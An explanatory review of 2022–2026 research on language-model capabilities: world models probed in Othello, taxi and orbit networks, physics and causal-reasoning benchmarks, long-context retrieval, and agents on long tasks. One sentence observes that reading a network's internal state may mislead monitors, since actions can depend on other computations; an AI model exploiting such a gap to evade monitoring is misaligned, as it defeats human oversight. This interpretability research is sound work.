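Newer models do better than older ones when they can analyse data themselves. *CausalDS* (2026) tests agents on causal data analysis. In its two sets of results, GPT-6 had pass rates of 96.1% and 90.4%, compared with 81.0% and 69.0% for GPT-5.5. The share of tasks that GPT-6 passed in all three attempts was lower, at 94.1% and 86.6%. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in *METER* and GPT-5.5 in *The Illusion of What If*, so the failures reported there may be smaller in current models. GPT-6's gains make this plausible, but success at data analysis does not establish that newer models make better predictions about people and institutions.

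*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder supplies the causal graph and all the numbers, so it can't test whether a model can identify evidence too weak to support a causal conclusion. Zhao and colleagues describe studies in which GPT models inferred causes where there were none, and others in which Qwen models answered that they lacked information that the text contained. They also note that few benchmarks use real medical records or legal cases.

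When someone delegates an analysis, this judgement often matters more than the calculation. If a manager gives an agent only the bottom row of the kidney-stone table, the agent can do the arithmetic correctly and still recommend B, the worse treatment. No formula can recover the right answer from that row, because it omits the stone sizes. A careful analyst would ask how the doctors had decided who got which treatment.

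## Whether accurate predictions show a world model

On CLadder, a simple classifier answered most of the causal questions correctly without representing any causes. More generally, a system can get the right answer without representing the situation that produces it, so accurate predictions alone don't show that it has a world model. A world model is an internal representation of a domain's state and rules that a system uses to make predictions. To test whether training on sequences produces one, researchers have trained networks on domains whose rules they know completely, including a board game, a street map and planetary orbits.

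### Reading a board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games of Othello. Each game was a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict the next move, and its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this. The researchers also trained the network without any games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, and its error rate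 on unseen games was only 0.02%.

They then used a probe, a small separate classifier, to test whether the network represented the board internally. They ran the network on many unfinished games and recorded the 512 numbers in its internal vector after the latest move. They trained the probe to predict from those numbers alone whether each square was empty, black or white, and tested it on new positions. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers, got at least 20% of squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe got 1.7% wrong at the best layer.

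*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the earlier linear probe failed. The network represents a disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is, so its representation of a black disc switches after every move. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

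To check whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited its internal representation of the board. For example, to change a white disc on E6 to black, they adjusted the vector in small steps until the probe classified E6 as black. They did the same at each later layer, then let the network finish its prediction. If the network uses this representation, it should now predict the moves that are legal with a black disc on E6.

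They counted illegal moves among the top predictions and legal moves missing from them. Measured against the altered board, the network made 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with one addition at each layer:

new vector = old vector + α × direction

The probe uses this direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength of the edit. The results on unreachable boards are especially good evidence that the network computes legal moves from a board, because its training data contained no such boards.

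### Information that may go unused

The case for a world model would have been much weaker without the edits, because a probe can read part of the board even from a network that makes no sensible use of it. In an untrained network, the more complex probe identified about 74% of squares correctly, compared with 53% for always answering "empty", although 93% of the network's predicted moves were illegal. The probe could do this because random weights still pass on some information about past moves.

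The trained network doesn't always seem to need its internal board either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the predicted moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the one where the full board first became readable. Few squares are empty by then and many of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, which suggests that the network combines at least two methods. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that edits of this kind affected the next move only at certain layers.

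These results matter for proposals to monitor an AI system by reading its internal state, because a probe could correctly decode what a network represents even when the network's next action depends on something else.

### A taxi driver with an impossible map

Conversely, a network can perform well even though its world model is badly wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for trips through Manhattan between pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides. Each sequence contained a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some networks learned from shortest routes and another from random walks.

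The networks did very well on the usual tests. Almost 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route on 97% of new trips.

Legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model, though. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random will still choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Only a test that looks many moves ahead would reveal that the program doesn't track the board.

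The researchers therefore compared longer continuations in two ways, counting a continuation as allowed if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. In the compression test, two different routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. The same continuations are possible after both routes, so the network should allow the same ones. In the distinction test, the intersections or destinations differ, and the network should allow a continuation only where it is possible.

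They also forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn, and the network continued from there.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Same situation treated alike | 10% | 50% |
| Real differences detected | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
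| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

The two networks were equally reliable on ordinary trips but differed when a road closed. One was trained only on shortest routes, while the other was trained on random walks, which include the kind of wandering that follows a detour.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's directions. Their method used real streets wherever it could, but the map still contained flyovers and streets that ran in impossible directions. Random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added them to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

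But the impossible map came from the network that handled detours well, so an incoherent map is poor evidence that a system will fail at a particular task. The compression test is also strict, because a pair of routes fails if the network treats even one continuation differently. The detour results are more useful for deciding whether to rely on such a system, since they show which changes it can handle.

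Vafa and colleagues ran the same two tests on two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games passed both and played almost perfectly even when the researchers forced moves. The version trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as they forced one. The success of the original Othello-GPT depended partly on its unusually varied training data.

### Orbits without Newton's law

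In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also applies to other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned this law. They trained the network on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

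Their main test, the inductive-bias probe, examines how a network generalises from a little new data. It has five steps:

1. Choose a possible world model and define its state. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on that state. The researchers made 100 tasks with 100 examples each.
3. Train a separate copy of the network on each task.
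4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and record their answers.
5. For each pair of inputs, measure how similar the answers are across the tasks, and compare the result with that of a learner that receives the true state.

If the network generalises from the state, copies of the network should give similar answers across tasks for two orbits in nearly the same state. The copies often gave different answers for such orbits, and they often failed to distinguish orbits whose states were very different.

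The researchers then trained the network directly on forces, but it predicted them poorly, even for our own solar system. They ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit the predictions, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of simulated solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple learner that had the true state, so the task was possible. The formulas are only the best short fits to bad predictions, not laws that the network had stored, but they show that the predictions followed no single law.

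The inductive-bias probe can also miss useful knowledge. In Othello, a trained transformer, the type of network used in language models, scored no better on the probe than an untrained one. But when the researchers taught both to tell which colour had more discs, the previously trained network was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%, so its earlier training had evidently taught it something about the board. In another experiment, a network trained to reproduce the board often got squares wrong. The wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so the network had still learned enough about the board for its original task.

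### A better predictor with less of the mechanism

The failure on orbits depended on details of the design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that neighbouring bins start with unrelated vectors, so the network has to learn from data that they are close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate a force that depends on them.

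Liu and colleagues gave a new network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions it could use. Under Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to determine the next if the time between them is short. With two positions, a probe could read the force from the network almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² was only about 0.9 for force but about 0.998 for the dimensions of the ellipse.

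The network given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. But it represented the force less well, so accurate predictions do not reliably show that a network has found the mechanism.

The study doesn't show that the two-position network uses Newton's law. Liu and colleagues read the force with probes but did not edit it to see whether the predicted orbit changed. The sun's pull was also the same in every simulation, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass.

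They conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model, which should also capture the mechanism behind the data. The survey *World Models* (2026) sets a lower standard. It defines a world model as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes over time and in response to an agent's actions, and that needs to represent only what is useful for prediction and control. By that standard, the taxi network trained on shortest routes arguably has a world model as long as no roads are closed.

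*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes a testable definition. A network uses a world model if it computes a simplified state of the world, then determines its output from that state alone. For example, a robot vacuum might use a camera image to work out its position on a floor plan, then choose its movements from that position. The definition excludes representations that follow trivially from the data or the task. It fits Othello-GPT well, because the edits show that the predicted moves depend on the internal board.

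The choice of definition matters to someone who relies on a system mainly when conditions change. Liu and colleagues expect a network that has learned the mechanism to perform better in situations unlike its training data. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Physics in large general models

All these networks were small by current standards, and the researchers trained each one from scratch on a single kind of sequence. Large language models were trained on maps, game rules and physics textbooks, so the results don't directly apply to them. The few comparable tests of general models used old ones. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about the seating order of three people when the clues allowed only one order. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them alike in only 21% of cases.

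In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the paths of planets in five simulated solar systems. Each path had 450 positions, and the prompt gave the true force at ten of them, labelled only as an "outcome". The models had to predict the force at the other positions, and most of their predictions were poor.

A solver who suspects an inverse-square law can quickly check whether the outcome multiplied by r², the squared distance from the sun, stays constant. In the sample prompt, the sun is at the origin and the first position with a known outcome is (−26.06, −7.01), so r² is 728.3. The outcome there is 0.00002908, which gives a product of 0.02118. At (−26.04, −7.08), the product is 0.02119. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), r² is 656.5, so the outcome should be about 0.02118 / 656.5 = 0.0000323. Newton's law was surely in the models' training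 data, so they probably either failed to recognise that it applied or made mistakes while producing hundreds of numbers, but the experiment can't show which.

Newer models have improved quickly at some physical reasoning. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang et al., 2026) tests whether models can infer hidden causes from images. One of its 20 simulated devices is a vehicle cabin in which balloons, balls and pendulums respond to the vehicle's motion. The model sees seven images of the inside and must name every control an unseen operator used at each of six steps. An answer with any mistake is marked wrong.

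GPT-6.1 Sol got 68.0% of the six-step sequences completely right, and the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra got 65.0%. The next best model, GPT-6 Luna, scored 28.5%, and the best model with downloadable weights scored 12.5%. The test did not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or any Gemini 4 model.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 83.7% on one-step questions. If its mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step, it would get six steps right only about 34% of the time (0.837⁶). Its actual score was twice that, so its mistakes must be concentrated in certain sequences. This pattern fits a model that understands some of the devices well and others poorly, rather than one that guesses each step separately.

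Predicting effects before anything moves is harder. The ARC-AGI-3 games let a player try an action and watch the result, but *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) shows only a still picture of a chain reaction that is about to start. It tested 30 models on scenes with ramps, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes. A push sets a ball rolling, and the model must say which people in the scene will die. A physics simulator supplies the correct answers.

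The scenes come in pairs that differ in one measurement, which determines what happens to one person. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket at one end of a seesaw. If the counterweight at the other end is 1.25 squares wide, the seesaw tips and its spikes hit the person below. If the counterweight is 1.50 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't tip. Claude Opus 5.5 got both scenes wrong. When it was given the necessary calculation with most of the numbers filled in, it got both right.

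The table gives results on 124 scenes. A model that gives the same answer to both scenes in every pair scores 50% in the first and third columns and 0% in the second.

| Model | Right about the deciding person | Both scenes in a pair fully right | Right about the deciding person, given the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% | 34% | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71% | 34% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70% | 34% | 83% |
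| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69% | 24% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 13% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 16% | 90% |

Trouble reading the picture explains little of this. When Ferrara replaced the picture with exact coordinates in text, the unaided scores of three Claude models changed by at most six percentage points. Telling the models which step to examine also usually helped little. The calculation helped much more, but it came with numbers that no still picture shows, such as the speed of the ball. Some unaided failures may therefore come from difficulty estimating these numbers rather than from a wrong idea of how a seesaw works. Ferrara did not test people, so it isn't clear how hard the scenes are for a person without a calculator.

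Models show similar weaknesses with videos. *PhysicsMind* (2026) tested models' grasp of balance, levers and inertia, using questions about images and short videos as well as videos the models generated. Many models relied on how a scene looked and often broke basic laws of mechanics. These results date from January, before the models in the table came out.

The models in *DominoBench* were also often confident when they were wrong. Four Claude models that completed the full set of 854 scenes gave the deciding person a probability of death of at least 80% or at most 20% in 63–76% of scenes. These confident predictions were right only 59–63% of the time. Checking only the uncertain predictions would have missed most of the mistakes.

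## Finding and combining information in long texts

A model can also get a prediction wrong because it missed a fact in its input. Several companies now offer models with context windows of about 1 million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, but these models may still fail to find a fact in the text or to use it once they find it.

### Early retrieval tests

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer. They moved that document to different places in the stack. The models did best when it came near the beginning or the end, and worse when it was in the middle.

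The same year, Greg Kamradt, now at the ARC Prize Foundation, popularised an even simpler test called the needle test, in which a tester hides a fact in a long, irrelevant text and asks the model to retrieve it. For example, the tester could insert "the spare key is under the blue pot" into a novel and ask where the spare key is. The tester then repeats this with the fact at many positions and in texts of many lengths. Leading models soon scored close to 100%.

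The dip in the middle has also shrunk. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2023 experiment with 20 documents per question and five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 6.8 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. With 500 questions per position, gaps of two or three points may be partly due to chance. Some gaps were wider in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Arabic.

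But some recent models still do worse on material in the middle of a text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed maths problems in texts of only 8,000 tokens that were full of similar questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved every problem at the end of the text but only 68% of those in the middle, and GLM-5.1 fell from 100% to 64%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did almost as well in the middle in the experiment by Li and colleagues, possibly because the surrounding text there consisted of documents rather than similar questions.

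The pattern also depends on the task. *MGAL* (2026) found the lowest accuracy in the middle when models worked with single words or whole paragraphs, but most models did best there when they had to fill in a missing sentence. Its analysis suggests that they filled in the sentence by relying on overlapping words and simple connectors. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that models may still be using information that is hard for them to use, so a dip in accuracy doesn't mean that a user can safely delete the middle of a long document.

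### Why position and length matter

One of several proposed causes is the way models encode position. Attention by itself does not account for the order of tokens, so developers add information about position. Many models rotate each token's vector by an angle that depends on its place in the text. How well two tokens match then depends partly on how far apart they are, so a relevant token can receive less attention because it is distant.

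*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) adjusted the position encoding of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model's score on NoLiMa, a hard test of finding a fact in a long text, rose from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000 tokens. Its average on a question-answering task rose only from 79.6% to 80.4%. Position encoding therefore appears to explain some of the accuracy lost on long texts, but much of the loss remains unexplained, since the adjusted model still failed most of NoLiMa.

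Another proposed cause is that attention has to be shared among more tokens. Suppose one relevant token has a match score that is higher by s than the scores of N irrelevant tokens. Attention uses an exponential function to turn scores into weights, so the relevant token's share is:

weight = eˢ / (eˢ + N)

If s is 7, the relevant token gets 52% of the weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens but only about 1% among 100,000. To keep its 52%, its score would have to rise by 4.6. Longer texts therefore make the task harder, but this calculation sets no fixed limit on length, because a real network has many layers that each apply attention several times, and training can teach it to make sharper distinctions.

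The calculation also assumes that all the irrelevant tokens match equally badly. But a longer text is more likely to contain distractors, passages similar enough to the relevant one to draw attention away from it. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) attributes losses in accuracy to this interference. In its test of only 40 questions, however, the answer's position mattered more than the amount of text. When the answer was in the first document, accuracy hardly changed between 10 and 30 documents.

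Training can remove much of the position effect. In *Make Position Uninformative* (2026), further training improved performance at the worst position in all six open models tested. Vicuna-7B gained up to 18 percentage points in the middle. The training used sets of 20 documents, but the improvement carried over to sets of 30. The dip is therefore at least partly learned, rather than an unavoidable result of these models' design.

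### Needles without shared words

In the spare-key example, the question and the needle share the words "spare key", so a model can find the answer by looking for a repeated phrase. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this overlap. One of its needles is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" To answer "Yuki", the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version replaces Dresden with the state of Saxony, which adds another step.

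The researchers tested 58 such pairs of questions and needles, hiding each needle in text made from short extracts of ten books. Each needle appeared at 26 depths in five texts, which gave 7,540 tests at each text length. They also removed passages that could suggest a wrong answer.

Comparing a model's score on long texts with its base score, measured on texts of up to 1,000 tokens, separates the effect of length from the difficulty of the question. A model's effective length is the longest text on which it still reaches 85% of its base score. GPT-4o's base score was 99.3%, so its threshold was 84.4%. It scored 89.2% at 8,000 tokens and 81.6% at 16,000, so its effective length was 8,000 tokens.

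| Model | Advertised window (tokens) | Effective length (tokens) | Base score | Score at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 8,000 | 99.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 128,000 | 2,000 | 97.3% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million | 2,000 | 92.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200,000 | 4,000 | 87.6% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 128,000 | under 1,000 | 84.9% | 13.7% |

Effective length depends on both the threshold and the task, so it is not a property of the model alone. Lowering the threshold from 85% to 80% would double GPT-4o's effective length to 16,000 tokens. But no reasonable threshold would bring these models' effective lengths close to their advertised context windows.

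Modarressi and colleagues also found that as questions required more steps, the length of the text mattered more than the needle's position. Restoring the shared words made the task much easier, but when a distractor contained shared words instead, accuracy fell severely. Reasoning models did better but still struggled beyond 16,000 tokens. All the models in the study are now obsolete, so the figures describe the field around the start of 2025.

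### Eight requests for the same poem

Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) uses distractors that are almost the same as the needle. The model receives a long conversation in which a user requests many pieces of writing, some of them several times in identical words, and must reproduce one particular reply. For example, the user might ask for a poem about rain eight times, with hundreds of other requests in between, and the model must repeat the fifth poem. All eight poems match the words "poem about rain", so the model must also work out which came fifth and avoid confusing it with the others. Most recent comparisons use this eight-needle version.

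Scores on that version rose quickly during 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gives the scores for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but none for Claude or Gemini models on it. CodingFleet lists the scores for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.6 at 1 million tokens, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives 76%, and AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* gives 78.3%.

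| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76–78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 26.3% |

The Claude and Gemini scores are for spring models that Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 have since replaced, so the table doesn't show how the companies compare now. Opus 4.7 scored less than half as high as the older Opus 4.6. Different test settings could explain some of that gap, but the newer model may also have been worse at this task. A company that upgrades its model should therefore test retrieval again.

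Astra's result is a large advance. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's long-standing problems, and for this kind of retrieval that seems right. It is unclear how far the skill extends, because MRCR conversations follow a fixed format and a developer could generate any number of them for training. The task also ends once the model has copied the right passage, whereas a lawyer who finds the right clause still has to work out what it means for the client.

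### When finding the fact is not enough

*MEMENTO* (2026), a study of agents that read long texts, cites *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du et al., 2025), whose title states its main finding. If this finding holds for current models, a model with a perfect score on a needle-in-a-haystack test may still reason worse in a long text than in a short one.

Zhang and colleagues tested reasoning more directly by placing school maths problems that models normally solve either at the end or in the middle of a long text. They also varied the surrounding text, using other maths problems with worked solutions, similar questions without answers, or unrelated news and encyclopedia prose. Each condition had 50 problems. None of the 11 existing benchmarks they reviewed controlled position, surrounding text and length together for reasoning tasks.

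The table shows accuracy for six of their nine models:

| Model | Among solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | Among unanswered questions, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% | 98% | 22% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 100% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 64% |
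| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 78% |

When the task was placed among solved problems, its position made almost no difference for four of these models, and the newer MiMo lost much less than its predecessor. Every model did worse when the task was in the middle of a series of unanswered questions, even in a short text. Zhang and colleagues tested five older models with unrelated prose, and most showed little or no loss. Position therefore reduced performance most when the surrounding text resembled the task.

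A possible reason is that the models may have often answered the wrong question. In the five older models, 76% of errors on problems in the middle matched the correct answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% of errors on problems at the end. A person given a page of unanswered questions would also need a clear sign of which one to solve, so this part of the experiment tests whether a model can identify its task as well as whether it can reason. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions could explain much of the effect.

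At 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end of the text brought all nine models to within four points of their usual accuracy, but at 64,000 tokens, two of the four models tested were still 10 and 12 points below it. Users can easily put the question last or repeat it there, but in some models this does not fully make up for the text's length.

### A pattern anywhere in the list

In a needle test, a model can stop reading once it has found the fact. Other questions, such as whether any of 300 contracts lacks a termination clause, require it to check the entire text. Jain and Velingker (2026) built a simple test of this kind in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*. The model receives about 26,000 random strings of letters (roughly 128,000 tokens) and must find five in a row that are in alphabetical order. With ordinary words, "apple, brick,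 cloud, dune, eagle" would be a correct answer.

A near-miss has two neighbouring words in the wrong order, as in "apple, cloud, brick, dune, eagle". The researchers added eight of these, either scattered through the list or grouped around the answer. In another version, the model had to find the longest ordered run without being told its length. The table gives accuracy with high reasoning effort:

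| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the ordered run | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| With eight scattered near-misses | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| With the near-misses grouped around the answer | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| Find the longest ordered run | 23% | 12% | 2% |

The models could tell the near-misses from the answer when they were close together, so the difficulty came from scattering them. When a model gave a wrong answer, its first word was always wrong, so it had failed to find the run rather than finding it and copying it badly.

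These scores understate what the models could do, because Jain and Velingker limited each response, including its reasoning, to 16,000 tokens, far fewer than writing out the list would take. Running out of tokens was the main cause of failure. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4's score on the basic task rose from 62% to 92%. It then fell to 10% when the researchers shortened the strings so that 60,000 fitted into a prompt of the same length. The number of items to check can therefore matter as much as the prompt's length.

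A short computer program would solve every version of the task, so a user with this kind of question should let the agent write one. This works less well for the 300 contracts, because a termination clause can be worded in many ways and a search for fixed words would miss some.

### Different losses for different skills

A single score can also hide which skill is failing. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on eight abilities, including retrieval, reasoning, understanding code and remembering conversations. For seven of the abilities, it measured performance at several input lengths up to 1 million tokens and averaged over the resulting curve.

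Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first when the range was extended to 1 million. This extension lowered overall scores by 24.3% on average, but by only 8.5% for Opus 4.6 and by 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. GPT-5.2 fell from fourth place to eighth. Its retrieval score dropped from 88.2 to 47.3 and its question-answering score from 74.9 to 30.5, but it scored 98.0 at learning a classification task from examples in the prompt.

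GPT-5.2's score declined partly because its window was far smaller than 1 million tokens, and the test software cut out the middle of any text that didn't fit. Lengths between 512,000 and 1 million tokens account for about half of the extended score, so a model with a smaller window loses many points there however well it uses the text it receives. Truncation doesn't explain all such declines, since Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts texts of that length and its retrieval score still fell from 85.0 to 49.7.

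ATLAS also provides direct evidence that testing retrieval is a poor substitute for testing the task a model will be used for. At lengths up to 128,000 tokens, models' retrieval scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with their scores for understanding code. Kimi-K2.6 ranked 18th on the basic skills of retrieval, aggregation and reasoning but sixth on practical tasks, while GPT-5.2 ranked third on basic skills but 12th on practical tasks.

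### Agents that gather their own text

In the tests described so far, the tester supplied the whole text. An agent must instead decide what to look up, and the results accumulate in its context. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) took 15 office tasks and enlarged the databases, inboxes and spreadsheets behind them without changing the instructions. In one task, the agent must find a student's final exams in course announcements and emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet. A program checks the result, and a single error counts as failure.

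When the relevant material was about 8,000 tokens long, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of its runs. It completed 34.0% at 128,000 tokens and 14.7% at 256,000. GPT-5.2 completed fewer than Claude at 8,000 tokens (72.0%) but more at 256,000 (21.3%). DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 78.7% to 6.7% over the same range.

In the records of the runs, the researchers found mistakes they rarely saw with short material. One agent had to search a shop for all products that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no matches and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Another correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. A third was told to keep the column names in a file but changed them.

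These results show what a user could expect from the agents on bigger jobs, but they don't isolate how well the models use a long context, because other things changed along with length. A larger inbox probably contains more exams to enter, and each one is another chance to make an error. An agent that handles each record correctly 99% of the time would complete a list of 10 without error in 90% of runs, but a list of 100 in only 37%. Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also had context windows smaller than 256,000 tokens, so they lost earlier material at the greatest length.

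Better software recovered some of the losses. The most effective change let the agent write code that called its tools and returned only the final result, which kept long intermediate outputs out of the context. At 128,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 24.0%. More elaborate software did not always help. Opus 4.5 fell from 34.0% to 26.7% in Anthropic's Claude Agent software, where it tended to start helper agents without giving them the tools they needed. Repeated summaries can lose details such as why a repair failed, so OpenAI has since let GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows in Codex, its coding software.

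### Learning a new rule from a document

Some failures occur in texts that are short by current standards. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench, which tests whether a model can learn something new from a document and apply it. Experts wrote 500 documents, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an invented product, and 1,899 tasks based on them. The average input was 10,400 tokens. The model they tested without the documents solved less than 1% of the tasks, so general knowledge was rarely enough.

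The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to use a software manual to plan an urgent drone delivery of hazardous material. The user told it to call a function that would bypass the safety checks. It correctly refused, because the function did not exist, but its alternative plan left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance. The plan also omitted the drone's number and the destination, both of which were in the text it was given.

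The low scores partly reflect strict marking. Tasks had about 17 requirements on average, and an answer had to meet all of them to pass. If a model met each requirement 92% of the time and its errors were independent, it would meet all 17 in only 24% of tasks. GPT-5.1's answers may therefore have been mostly right. But a single missed requirement, such as airspace clearance, can make a drone delivery plan unusable.

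Dou and colleagues found that each model ignored relevant material in at least 55% of its failed answers and misapplied it in at least 60%, with many answers showing both errors. Stronger models ignored less but misapplied about as much, which suggests that better retrieval alone would not fix many of these errors. Models also succeeded less often as inputs grew longer.

### Results from before the autumn models

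These five 2026 studies predate the current leading models, and none reports results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The newest systems in LOCA-bench and CL-bench include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. PredicateLongBench goes up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and ATLAS includes GPT-5.5. Zhang and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Given Astra's MRCR scores, the retrieval losses in ATLAS would probably be much smaller today. It is harder to say how much the other results would improve, because retrieval and practical skill diverged in ATLAS, and many CL-bench failures involved material the model had found but misapplied. Reasoning can also fail long before the context window is full when each conclusion depends on the previous one, as *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) found for GPT-5.5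 and Claude Opus 4.7.

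## Carrying intermediate results through many steps

A bank statement lists the opening balance and every payment, so a model that needs one of those figures only has to find it. If the statement leaves out the running balance, the model has to compute the balance after the fortieth payment, and a mistake at the third payment makes every later balance wrong. Researchers call this skill state tracking, which means keeping a changing quantity or situation correct through a series of updates. Long jobs depend on it, for example when an agent has to track which files it has fixed or how much of a budget is left.

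### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is then:

P(success) = pⁿ

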